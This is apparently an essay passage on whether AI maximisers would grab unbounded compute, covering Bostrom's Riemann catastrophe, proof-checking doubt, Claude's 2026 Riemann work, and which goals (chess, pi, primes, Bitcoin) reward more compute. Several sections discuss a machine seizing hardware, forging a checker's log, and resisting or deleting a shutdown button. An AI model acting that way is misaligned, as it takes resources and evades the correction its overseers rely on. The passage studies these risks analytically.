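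In *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), Pascal Michel sets out a theorem that for ZFC, and for weaker systems such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, there is a Turing machine that never stops although the system can't prove it. Until somebody proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, nobody could rule out that its machine was one of these. A correctly built Riemann machine is now known never to halt, like an older machine for Fermat's Last Theorem. James Randels described that older machine in his 1965 doctoral dissertation, but nobody knew whether it would halt until Andrew Wiles's proof of 1994 showed that it can't.

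Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742. A program can test these even numbers in order, trying all pairs of smaller primes, and halt if it reaches one that no pair adds up to. On BusyBeaverWiki's list, the smallest verified Turing machine of this type has 25 states, and Google DeepMind has published one with 21 that awaits independent verification. An AI asked to settle Goldbach's conjecture today would be in the same position as an AI asked about the Riemann hypothesis a few years ago.

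The twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is harder to settle by search because no single example could prove or refute it. If it were false, a program listing the pairs would reach the last one and keep searching, with nothing in its output to show that it was the last.

Turing's theorem covers every possible program, not just those that list strings, so a cleverer prover can't escape it. But it supports the catastrophe less than it may seem to, because it shows only that no single method gives a correct limit for every statement. An AI might still find a reason to stop in a particular case, such as a proof from stronger axioms that its original axioms can't settle the question. For the Riemann hypothesis, that proof would also show that the hypothesis is true, because if it were false, there would be an exception that the AI could check.

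The theorem also doesn't imply that more compute is likely to help. Suppose the AI starts with an even chance that a proof exists, and plans a search that would find any existing proof 90 per cent of the time. If the search fails, the chance that a proof exists falls to about 9 per cent. If the search would have found one 99 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Failed searches reduce the chance without removing it, and the remaining uncertainty is enough to keep a maximiser searching if it has no penalty for using compute.

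### Doubt after success

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine may keep seeking more computers even after it finds a proof. He imagines an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. Its sensors and memory provide only uncertain evidence that it has made them, so a rational agent would never assign a probability of exactly zero to having failed. If it has nothing else to do with its resources, it could count the paperclips again, inspect them for defects, or build more computers to look for ways it might have gone wrong.

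Nate Soares made a similar argument in a talk at Google (Soares, 2017, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*). He uses the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. He treats the broom as a program that predicts how well each available action would score and picks one with a high expected score. The broom has a reason to keep pouring even though the goal looks modest and extra water earns no extra points. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full and still has buckets to hand, more water slightly raises that probability, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means a little above the brim. Mickey also wanted the broom not to try too hard, but the score leaves that out.

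Soares assumes only that the broom keeps looking for actions that score better than stopping. He doesn't assume that it finds the best possible action, since it may not have time to evaluate them all. His argument also shows that capping the score doesn't limit the broom's effort.

Although a correct proof is certain in a way that the contents of a cauldron are not, a machine can still be wrong about whether it has one, because it relies on physical hardware and software. A memory fault could have changed a symbol, the checking program could have a bug, or the formal statement could differ from the hypothesis people had in mind.

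Suppose the machine assigns a 10 per cent chance to its proof containing an error. Each check misses an error 1 per cent of the time and never rejects a correct proof. If the checks are independent, the chance that ten checks all miss an error is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The third column below adds a one-in-a-million chance that, if the proof is wrong, none of the checkers can detect the error.

| Checks passed | Chance of an error if checks are independent | Chance of an error with a possible shared flaw |
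|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

An eleventh check raises the expected score only because the machine can try to repair or replace the proof if the check finds an error. Even if the machine always succeeded, the gain would be about 10⁻²¹ of a point. That is still more than zero, so a maximiser that loses nothing by using compute runs the check.

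The possible shared flaw keeps the chance of error at about one in ten million or higher, however many similar checks the machine runs. Other mathematicians reran the check of the 2026 proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Running the same software on another computer protects against a faulty chip, but not against a bug in the software or a wrongly stated theorem. To reduce the chance of error further, the machine would need a different kind of checker, perhaps one it wrote from scratch for a new type of chip. Even then, both kinds of checker could share a flaw, so the machine would have a reason to keep building new kinds instead of repeating the same checks.

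Doubt after success is still easier to control than the original search. Suppose the machine loses a trillionth of a point for each check. If the checks are independent, it stops after six. On the illustrative curve, the same penalty on each gigawatt-year left it searching until it had used ten billion of them. The shared flaw weakens this result, because a new kind of checker could gain the machine up to a ten-millionth of a point, about 100,000 times the penalty for one check.

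A machine that has probably succeeded also has less to lose. Before it finds a proof, a failed attempt to seize computers could remove most of its chance of success. Afterwards, if its goal requires only that it found a correct proof at some point, being switched off would remove only its chance to correct an unlikely mistake. An attempt with poor odds might then be worthwhile, even for a gain of 10⁻²¹. This changes if the goal also requires people to receive and keep the proof, since a fight with them would put that at risk.

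### Scoring an event instead of a belief

A designer could try to remove the doubt by rewarding a recorded event. The machine would score 1 if a particular checker accepted its file before a certain date, whether or not the proof was correct. A hidden bug in the checker or a badly stated theorem would no longer matter to the score.

Formal checking removes doubt about the proof, but not necessarily about whether the checker accepted it. A planner that chooses actions by their expected score could still assign some probability to having misread the checker's output or to its own memory being wrong. To reduce that doubt, it could submit the file again or build a better instrument to read the checker's log. An ordinary theorem prover avoids this because it is programmed to exit when the checker accepts. It doesn't estimate the probability that it has succeeded, and it stops even if it hasn't.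 So a program can stop without being certain if stopping isn't one of the plans it compares by expected score. An agent that accepts any plan with a good enough expected score could also stop without being certain.

Soares also warns that a larger system whose overall task has an end may contain parts that pursue open-ended aims of their own, such as making the best use of memory. An exit instruction for the main task helps only if it stops those parts too.

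Another reply is that real machines can't represent ever smaller gains. Computers usually store fractions in 64 bits, and the largest number below 1 in that format is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. In the example with independent checks, the machine's estimated chance of success rounds to exactly 1 after the eighth check, so a ninth appears to add nothing.

It would be unwise to rely on rounding to stop the machine. If the program stores the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, the same 64 bits can hold numbers as small as 10⁻³⁰⁸, enough to register improvements from about 150 checks. If the checks might share a flaw, the remaining doubt of one in ten million is too large to round away whichever chance is stored. When rounding does hide a gain, stopping and continuing are tied, and whether the machine builds more computers depends on how the program breaks ties. Even a very small penalty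 for using compute would break the tie in favour of stopping.

Rewarding the event also gives the machine a new way to succeed without a proof. If the score depends on the checker's output, the machine could alter the checker, exploit a bug in it or write "accepted" into the log. These may be much easier than finding a proof, and they would work even if the statement has no proof. This makes the catastrophe less likely in one respect, because a machine that can forge its result doesn't need a planet's worth of computers. But its users get no proof, and if the score requires the record to survive, the machine has a reason to stop them from correcting it.

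Soares found the same difficulty with a button for suspending a machine. If the machine's score depends on whether someone has pressed the button, it has a reason to influence that choice. He considered adjusting the score so that the machine expects the same total either way. The machine then won't deliberately tamper with the button. But it behaves as though nobody will ever press it, and will approve updates that delete the button as unused code. In 2017 he knew of no method that kept the button working without giving the machine a reason to control it.

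A designer could instead define acceptance mathematically. The machine would score 1 if its file contained a string that a specified checking procedure accepts when carried out correctly, whatever any physical checker displays. The machine would then gain nothing by altering the checker or its log. But the machine's hardware can fail, so it would again be uncertain whether it had carried out the procedure correctly, and a maximiser could always use more compute to reduce that uncertainty.

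## What happened when AI was set to work on the Riemann hypothesis?

Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis twice in 2026. The first attempt, in July and August, didn't prove it but led to a new theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. The second, with Levent Alpöge, led to the proof in November.

### A failed attempt that produced a different theorem

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, started the first attempt by asking an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. He used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets the model run commands, read and write files, and start copies of itself, called agents, to work on parts of a problem. An appendix to *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) describes the work. In the first session, Claude generated and critically reviewed more than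 600 approaches. Of these, 106 were coherent as fragments, but none was even a partial proof.

Sumner told Claude to try again and to have more faith in its capabilities. Claude replied that the surviving fragments were known theorems, restatements of the hypothesis, numerical checks or near-tautologies, and that confidence wouldn't turn any of them into a proof. It agreed to make a full effort as long as it could honestly report whatever survived. According to Anthropic, the second session took a day and a half and used about 60 agents. Over both sessions, Claude wrote 31 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and produce.

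Two of the agents supplied the key steps and thirteen contributed supporting ideas. Thirty made no progress, and the rest reviewed the work or drafted the paper. Each agent had to test its ideas on functions that resemble the zeta function but for which the corresponding hypothesis is known to be false. If an argument also worked for those functions, it had to contain a mistake.

The resulting theorem is that at least two-thirds of the nontrivial zeros are simple (not repeated) and have a real part of exactly 1/2. The previous record was five-twelfths, or about 42 per cent. A refinement raises the new figure to 67.25 per cent.

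Claude's first version reached only one half. It takes a long stretch containing *N* zeros and uses them to build a certain matrix, which is a square table of numbers. Every matrix of this kind has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. Leaving aside small errors, each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does each *pair* of zeros off the line. If there are *p* pairs off the line, then *N* − 2*p* zeros are on it, and at most *N* − *p* eigenvalues are positive. A calculation with primes shows that at least 3*N*/4 are positive, so *p* is at most *N*/4, and at least half of the zeros are on the line.

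One agent found this in three and a half hours while looking for something else. The best possible adjustment to the calculation raised the half only to 0.5066. The next day, another agent proved a sharper inequality about the same matrix, which gave two-thirds. The proof machine in the story would have scored nothing for the theorem. Anthropic staff later showed that arguments using the same information about primes can't get beyond about 68 per cent, so a machine that kept refining this method would have gained almost nothing from more compute.

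After ten rounds of independent checking, Claude judged that further review by copies of itself would add no information and that a human number theorist needed to check the argument. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then checked it, and Claude and another employee translated it into Lean. Lamzouri (2026) reached the same bounds with a simpler proof in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*.

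In this attempt, most of the pressure to continue came from Sumner, who sent messages such as "keep going", while the model recommended handing the work over. That is encouraging, but it is one case, described by the company that sells the model. The model's advice was also about when to stop checking a finished argument, and a system can advise sensibly on that without ever having had the chance to take more hardware.

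### The November proof

In August, Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October, OpenAI said that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Mathematicians regarded this weaker statement, that the real parts of all the zeros lie below some fixed number less than 1, as a stepping stone. Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, in a short note on his website. The note's timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement to 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the note at length in his newsletter thezvi.

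Alpöge writes that he chose the direction, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a function that has a repeated zero at each solution to an equation. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counting repeats, and this limits the number of solutions.

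Repeated zeros are easy to detect by differentiation, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude proposed replacing differentiation with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, it suggested a chain of length √*X*.

People are still working out how the argument fits together. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with AI models from three companies. It derives the hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers and two other estimates, then reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said he was excited that somebody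 had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the solution came from AI. He noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

In the story, the people who asked for a proof died before they could read the answer, though it would have satisfied them. Many mathematicians wanted an explanation as well as a proof, but a goal that rewards only a valid proof gives no credit for an explanation. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided by early December whether to pay Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules predate AI, and the institute won't award the prize until formal verification is complete.

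### How people checked it

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Some accounts also mention 250,000 pages. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* gives this as the solution's length, while Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), an anonymous blog post, says it refers to a separate, unpublished draft. International Business Times Australia reports that Alpöge apologised for a joke about the page count, so the line count is safer to use.

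The day after the announcement, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had vetted Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

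The communities also considered that the files might contain malicious code. They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't execute anything, which made it harder for a false proof to pass by interfering with the check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared more than 8,000 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, in case somebody had altered the library. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound, which partly addresses the worry that different checkers might share a flaw.

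Two older versions of checkers couldn't process the file because they didn't support one of its definitions, but a newer version of one accepted it. A third checker reached its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

| Work | Time | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof and writing it in Lean | About six weeks | Undisclosed |
| Checking the full proof with nanoda | 27 minutes 42 seconds | 80 processor threads |
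| Checking the full proof with con-leche | 3 minutes 15 seconds | 64 processor threads |
| Checking the shortened proof with six checkers | 5 hours | University servers |

The con-leche run amounts to about three and a half hours of single-threaded work, and the nanoda run to about 37 hours. If the server running nanoda drew one kilowatt, the check used about half a kilowatt-hour. These times exclude compiling the original files, but anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and skip that step. A proof of this kind is a *certificate*, an answer that takes far less work to check than to find.

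On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude published a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed all his checks. The five hours in the table cover six checkers, including Lean's own, that use one thread at a time, so they don't show that the shorter proof is harder to check. Because the proof could be shortened so much, the size of the first version is a poor guide to how much reasoning the theorem requires.

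### How much compute did it take?

Anthropic disclosed that the August theorem took 31 million tokens, but there is no known public figure for the November proof. At a guess of ten tokens a line, the original Lean files alone would come to 170 million tokens, more than five times the August total. The true figure could be much lower, because scripts may have generated some of those lines, or much higher, because the estimate leaves out drafts and failed attempts.

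Grey Enlightenment guesses that the work took at least 1,000 times as much computation as its author's own mathematical project, on which he had spent about $1,300. At the same prices, that would be at least $1.3 million. He had no inside information, and subscription prices are a poor guide to a laboratory's costs. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*, a Polish news report, says AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on compute for problems of this kind, but it gives no figure for this one.

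Even the larger of these figures is tiny by the story's standards. If the proof cost $50 million and all of that went on electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the money would have bought about 6 per cent of a gigawatt-year, or nine minutes of the world's electricity output. Much of the money would actually go on chips and buildings, so the energy would be less.

The illustrative curve used earlier gives about a half per cent chance of success at that amount of compute. One success doesn't establish the right curve for the Riemann hypothesis, but it suggests that the chance rose much earlier than the illustration assumed. These estimates leave out Claude's training, OpenAI's work on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and 167 years of earlier mathematics.

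The compute OpenAI used on another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is even harder to estimate. In early September, the company claimed that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, but the compute used in that time depends on how many machines it ran on, which could be one or ten thousand.

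Geekweek reports accusations that OpenAI gave earlier researchers too little credit for that result, and says OpenAI's proof hasn't been confirmed with as much certainty as the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof. They announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

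Published costs can also mislead because companies choose which results to announce. OpenAI said in the summer that it had solved ten older problems for less than $2,000 each in tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If it solved one problem in twenty, each solution would have cost closer to $40,000. That is still cheap, but a machine would need this figure, which includes the failed attempts, to estimate how much compute to use on the next problem.

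### Should the outcome reassure anyone?

People chose the problem, supplied the computers and decided when the work was finished. Claude's final goal wasn't to find a proof, and it didn't have free access to the world's resources, so the case can't show what an agent with that goal and that access would do. But it disproved the assumption that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might need a planet's worth of computers.

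The best argument for reassurance is that an AI system settled the hypothesis in 2026, long before anybody could build anything on the scale of the solar system. In Bostrom's version, the AI becomes able to rebuild the solar system while it still can't settle the hypothesis. If the 2026 order is typical, a machine powerful enough to cause the catastrophe will find most questions of this kind easy and will have little to gain from more hardware. The proof also ended in a certificate that ordinary computers could check within minutes, so its users had no practical reason to build larger ones to verify it.

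Understanding AI raises another possibility, that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A system could then prove famous theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Taking over the world's power stations against resistance is a similar but much harder task, since it also depends on predicting people and dealing with surprises.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion. After the announcement, he wrote that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Nobody can make a weapon from that uranium, but the same process might soon produce material that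 could be used in one.

This argument is about ability, so the amount of compute behind the proof doesn't refute it. If anything, a low figure makes Yudkowsky's concern more serious, because it means very capable systems need less hardware than people thought. But his claim that the methods will carry over to other testable tasks is a prediction, and a proof in Lean is unusually easy to test. A checker can reject a bad step at once, whereas a plan to acquire a power station may take months to fail and may not allow a second attempt.

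Mowshowitz was less shaken because earlier advances in mathematics had already changed his expectations. The timing still surprised him, and he shows that most forecasts were far off. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. Five weeks before it, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had suggested "maybe 2050". People can no longer feel safe on the grounds that such results are decades away.

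Claude's own forecast was worse. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, it put the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days at 0.05 per cent, and said anything above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated. This matters for the thought experiment because a maximiser acts on its estimate of *P*(*C*), not the true value. Suppose a machine believes it has a 0.05 per cent chance with its present computers and would have a 75 per cent chance with a million gigawatt-years. Even if a failed attempt to seize the extra computers would get it switched off, trying immediately looks worthwhile to it if the attempt has a better than one in 1,500 chance of succeeding. A machine that knew it could find a proof with its present computers would have almost nothing to gain from the attempt.

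A more patient machine would have tried its existing computers first and found the proof before it had any reason to expand. It might still have doubted the proof, but it would have gained very little by removing that doubt. Other problems might take longer, such as P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, a prediction market put the chance of a resolution before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, up from 5 per cent a week earlier. Mowshowitz thinks the market overreacted. If P versus NP is still unresolved when some system can acquire its own hardware, that system could expand before it finds an answer, as in Bostrom's story.

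## Which goals have an end, and which always reward more computation?

A machine whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis would now have almost no use for more computers, but many other goals have no end point, or have one that no computer on Earth could reach. Three tests help sort goals: whether the score has a maximum, whether a finite amount of compute can reach it, and whether the system can tell when it has.

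With a *capped goal*, a finite amount of compute can earn the full score, after which more compute adds nothing. With an *uncapped goal*, more compute always raises the expected score. The *marginal value of compute* is how much one more unit adds to the expected score.

A goal can reward more computation forever even if its score has an upper limit. Suppose a designer tries to keep a machine's ambitions small by giving it a score of 1 − 1/*n* for calculating *n* digits of π. A thousand digits score 0.999 and a million score 0.999999. The score never reaches 1, but each extra digit raises it. Prediction accuracy can behave similarly, because the error shrinks towards a lower limit set by randomness in the data.

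A goal can also have a maximum that no finite amount of computation can reach. For example, a machine might score 1 only after it has checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number, one at a time. It would never finish, because there are infinitely many even numbers.

The third test matters because a machine that can't tell when it has finished will behave much the same whether its goal is capped or uncapped. Even a finished proof can't provide complete certainty, so in practice the test is whether a check that needs little compute can leave so little doubt that even a tiny penalty for using more compute outweighs the value of removing it.

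### Goals that end in a certificate

Factorisation passes all three tests. The number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding those two primes takes a search, but anyone can check the answer with one multiplication and a quick test that each factor is prime. The search also has a limit that can be calculated in advance. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so about 12 billion trial divisions would be enough here.

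A proof is just as easy to recognise, but there may not be one. The same is true of code that passes a fixed set of tests. If one test expects a function to return 3 and another expects 4 for the same input, no program passes both, and a machine that doesn't detect the contradiction could keep writing programs forever.

The goal "write code that passes these 200 tests" ends when all 200 pass, as long as the tests stay fixed. The goal "write code that works for every user" gives the machine a reason to keep testing, because passing 200 tests is only evidence that the code will work on inputs nobody has tried.

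### Checkers and chess

Checkers, or draughts on an eight-by-eight board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They began in 1989. At the peak in 1992 they used more than 200 processors, and in the final year they ran an average of 50 computers.

They worked backwards from finished games to calculate the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forwards from the opening until each line of play reached one of these positions. The forward search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps, one for every five million positions in the game. It could skip most positions because one good reply is enough to refute a move, so the other replies don't need to be checked.

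The program that managed the search sent about 15 million positions for detailed analysis. A later clean-up showed that 3.3 million would have been enough, but nobody could have known in advance which ones. The team took seven years to calculate the results for positions with up to eight pieces, and stopped in 1996 because the rest was still too hard. When they restarted in 2001, better hardware helped them repeat the same calculation in a month.

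The checkers result is much harder to check than the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Schaeffer and colleagues stored only the top of the proof, about ten million positions, because they didn't have room for the rest. Following a line from one of those positions to the endgame takes about two minutes of searching, so one computer would need 38 years to recheck them all. The team verified its results as it went, and others independently confirmed some of the calculations.

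Chess is finite too, but it has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions. Even if a search could skip the same proportion of them as in checkers, it would need at least 10¹⁹ times as many steps. Solving chess is a capped goal in principle, but the cap is so high that a maximiser would want all the hardware it could get. A designer who knows that a task is finite still needs an estimate of its size to judge how much hardware a maximiser would want.

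### Digits, primes and theorems

Nobody can finish calculating π, because its digits never end. The record is 314 trillion digits, which the technology website StorageReview reached in November 2025 after 110 days on a single server. According to TechRadar's *Anyone for a slice of record pi?*, the previous record of 300 trillion took about 225 days. If the new server drew two kilowatts, its electricity would have cost about $530 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, though the machine itself would have cost far more.

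Returns to compute fall very slowly for a machine that earns a point for every digit. In Alexander Yee's benchmark tables on the website of *y-cruncher*, the program that set the record, computing ten times as many digits typically takes about 14 times as long, so the time per digit rises by only about 40 per cent. If that ratio held, a calculation could grow a thousandfold before the time per digit tripled. By contrast, on the illustrative curve for a proof, going from one gigawatt-year to a thousand made the next gigawatt-year about 800 times less valuable. A small charge for compute that would eventually stop the proof machine might therefore have almost no effect on the digit machine.

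Yee also roughly estimates that any calculation longer than about two or three years would finish sooner on future hardware, even counting the wait. This limits the length of a single run for somebody who buys computers. A machine that could design and build its own would have a reason to do that before starting the calculation.

Primes never run out either, as Euclid proved, so there is always a larger one to find. The largest known prime is 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. Luke Durant, a former Nvidia employee, found it in October 2024 with software from the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS, 2024). PC Gamer's *A former Nvidia employee discovered the world's largest known prime number* reports that he used a few thousand graphics cards in data centres across 17 countries, and Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number* reports that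 he spent about $2 million. It was the first new record in nearly six years, and the GIMPS home page still listed it as the newest in February 2026.

Durant's number is a *Mersenne prime*, a prime that is one less than a power of 2. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. If there are only finitely many, a machine told to find the largest one has a goal with a maximum, and a finite search would reach it. But the machine could not confirm that it had finished without a proof that no larger one exists.

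Even a prime's place in the list of Mersenne primes can take years to establish. In June 2025, more than nine years after finding 2^74,207,281 − 1, GIMPS volunteers finished double-checking all the smaller candidates and confirmed that it was the 49th.

"Prove as many theorems as possible" is the easiest of these goals to satisfy with trivial results. A program can prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on for as long as it runs. A record for the most theorems proved would not be meaningful, because the total depends on which theorems count. If only theorems that mathematicians find interesting count, the program can't inflate its score with sums, but the goal still has no end unless mathematicians stop finding new theorems interesting.

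### Shortest routes and shortest proofs

A delivery driver who has to visit 20 towns and return to the first can choose from about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. At least one of them is the shortest, so the goal of finding the shortest route can be fully achieved, but it is hard to tell whether a good route is the best one.

Trying every route would settle it, but there is often a quicker way. Any round trip uses two roads at each town, so the planner can add up the lengths of the two shortest roads at every town and halve the total, since each road joins two towns. No round trip can be shorter than the result. If the result is 1,000 kilometres and the planner has found a route of that length, it can stop. If its best route is 1,050 kilometres, more searching can save at most 50. It can then look for a shorter route or for a better argument that none exists.

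More computation can improve the answer by at most the gap between the best answer so far and the best possible answer. Someone who pays for computing time can use this limit to decide whether to continue. A maximiser that isn't charged for computing time continues until the gap closes.

A first proof also limits the search for the shortest one, because only shorter strings need checking. If the first proof has 1,000 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 100, there are about 10¹⁹⁹⁸ shorter strings. Even the shortened version of the 2026 Riemann proof is far too long for anyone to show that it is the shortest by checking every shorter string.

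Finding the shortest *program* that prints a given text is even worse. To rule out a shorter program, the machine has to determine whether that program would ever print the text and stop, which is the halting problem again. The machine might find the shortest program early and never be able to confirm that it is the shortest.

### When the score depends on rivals

For some goals, the benefit of more compute depends on how much a machine's competitors use. A chess program that needs to beat one opponent can stop improving once it reliably wins. If the opponent then buys a faster computer, the program needs one too.

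Even after a game is solved, more computation can still help with some goals. The checkers proof guarantees at least a draw, so a program whose goal is never to lose gains nothing from more computation. But the proof doesn't always show how to win after the opponent makes a mistake. A program whose goal is to win as often as possible could use more compute to find those wins, or to set traps for a particular opponent.

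Trading works similarly when the profit comes from noticing a wrong price before anyone else. A firm that doubles its computers may get there first more often, but if every firm does the same, each may win about as often as before while spending more on electricity. Some trading research also uncovers information that nobody had, so the extra compute isn't always wasted.

A simple model shows how much rivals will spend. Suppose a prize is worth *P*, each unit of compute costs *c*, and the chance of winning equals a competitor's share of the total compute *N*. A competitor with *n* units expects a profit of *nP*/*N* − *cn*. One more unit is worth buying until *P*(*N* − *n*)/*N*² falls to *c*. If there are *k* equal competitors, their total spending is

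*cN* = *P*(1 − 1/*k*)

Two competitors together spend half the prize's value on compute. Ten spend 90 per cent of it, and a very large number spend nearly all of it.

### Bitcoin mining

Mining Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central bank, is close to a pure case of this model. *Miners* are people or companies whose computers compete to add the next block of payments to a shared record. The winner collects newly created coins and some fees. To win, a miner has to find a number that gives a small enough result when it is combined with the block and scrambled by a fixed procedure. No known method is faster than trying one number after another. A miner's expected return is therefore the reward multiplied by its share of all the computing power, as *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* (2018), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, explains.

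Buying more machines increases one miner's share but doesn't increase the supply of coins. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty so that blocks arrive about ten minutes apart. If all the miners double their computing power, blocks arrive every five minutes until the next adjustment, which doubles the difficulty and restores the ten-minute gap. The miners then do twice as much work for the same number of coins.

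Recorded block times show the lag. In October 2025, when computing power was growing, blocks arrived every nine and a half minutes on average (Harper and Farahani, *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*, 2025). Early in one period in August 2026, the gap between blocks was 10 minutes 19 seconds (Hashrate Index, *Roundup (August 10, 2026)*).

China's 2021 ban on mining removed about half of the network's computing power, which fell to 57.5 billion billion attempts a second, according to TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026). By mid-2026 the network was making about 920 billion billion attempts a second, 16 times as many. Yet it was producing only half as many new coins, about 450 a day, because the rules had halved the reward in April 2024.

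The extra work makes the network safer by making it more expensive to gain most of the computing power, which would let an attacker rewrite recent payments. In *Trust at Scale*, the economist Eric Budish (2025) bases his analysis on the requirement that such an attack be expensive and on a second condition, that honest miners compete until their profits fall to zero, so their spending equals their revenue.

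Bitcoin miners' revenue was about $28.5 million a day in July 2026, according to *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026), a report by VanEck, an investment firm that holds Bitcoin. If miners spent all of that on electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, they could buy about 208 terawatt-hours a year. They also have to pay for machines, buildings and staff, so they should use less unless they accept losses or find cheaper power.

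The most recent estimate from the University of Cambridge is close to that limit. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026), a Cambridge researcher presented a preliminary figure of about 190 terawatt-hours a year for December 2025, up from 138 in June 2024. That is an average of about 22 gigawatts. The estimate draws on a survey of companies with a little more than half of the network's computing power. It predates a fall in revenue, so it isn't strictly comparable with the limit. The June 2024 figure was about 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity consumption, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025).

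Cambridge also publishes a daily index of Bitcoin's electricity use. 21shares' *Myth*, a page by a company that sells Bitcoin funds, gives the figure as about 151 terawatt-hours a year. The index assumes that revenue limits spending, so it isn't independent evidence for that claim. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that the model includes only machines that would be profitable at five cents a kilowatt-hour. Without that assumption, the upper estimate would be useless, because if every miner used the least efficient device capable of the work, Bitcoin would need more electricity than the world generates.

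Miners' response to falling income is better evidence. Mining difficulty reached a record in October 2025, when Bitcoin's price peaked, and was 19 per cent lower ten months later, according to the research firm Four Pillars (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout* reports that the mining company Core Scientific paid $41.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 to cancel an order for chips that the investment firm CoinShares called the most efficient mining hardware ever made. Core Scientific cancelled the order because more computers would have lowered its profit.

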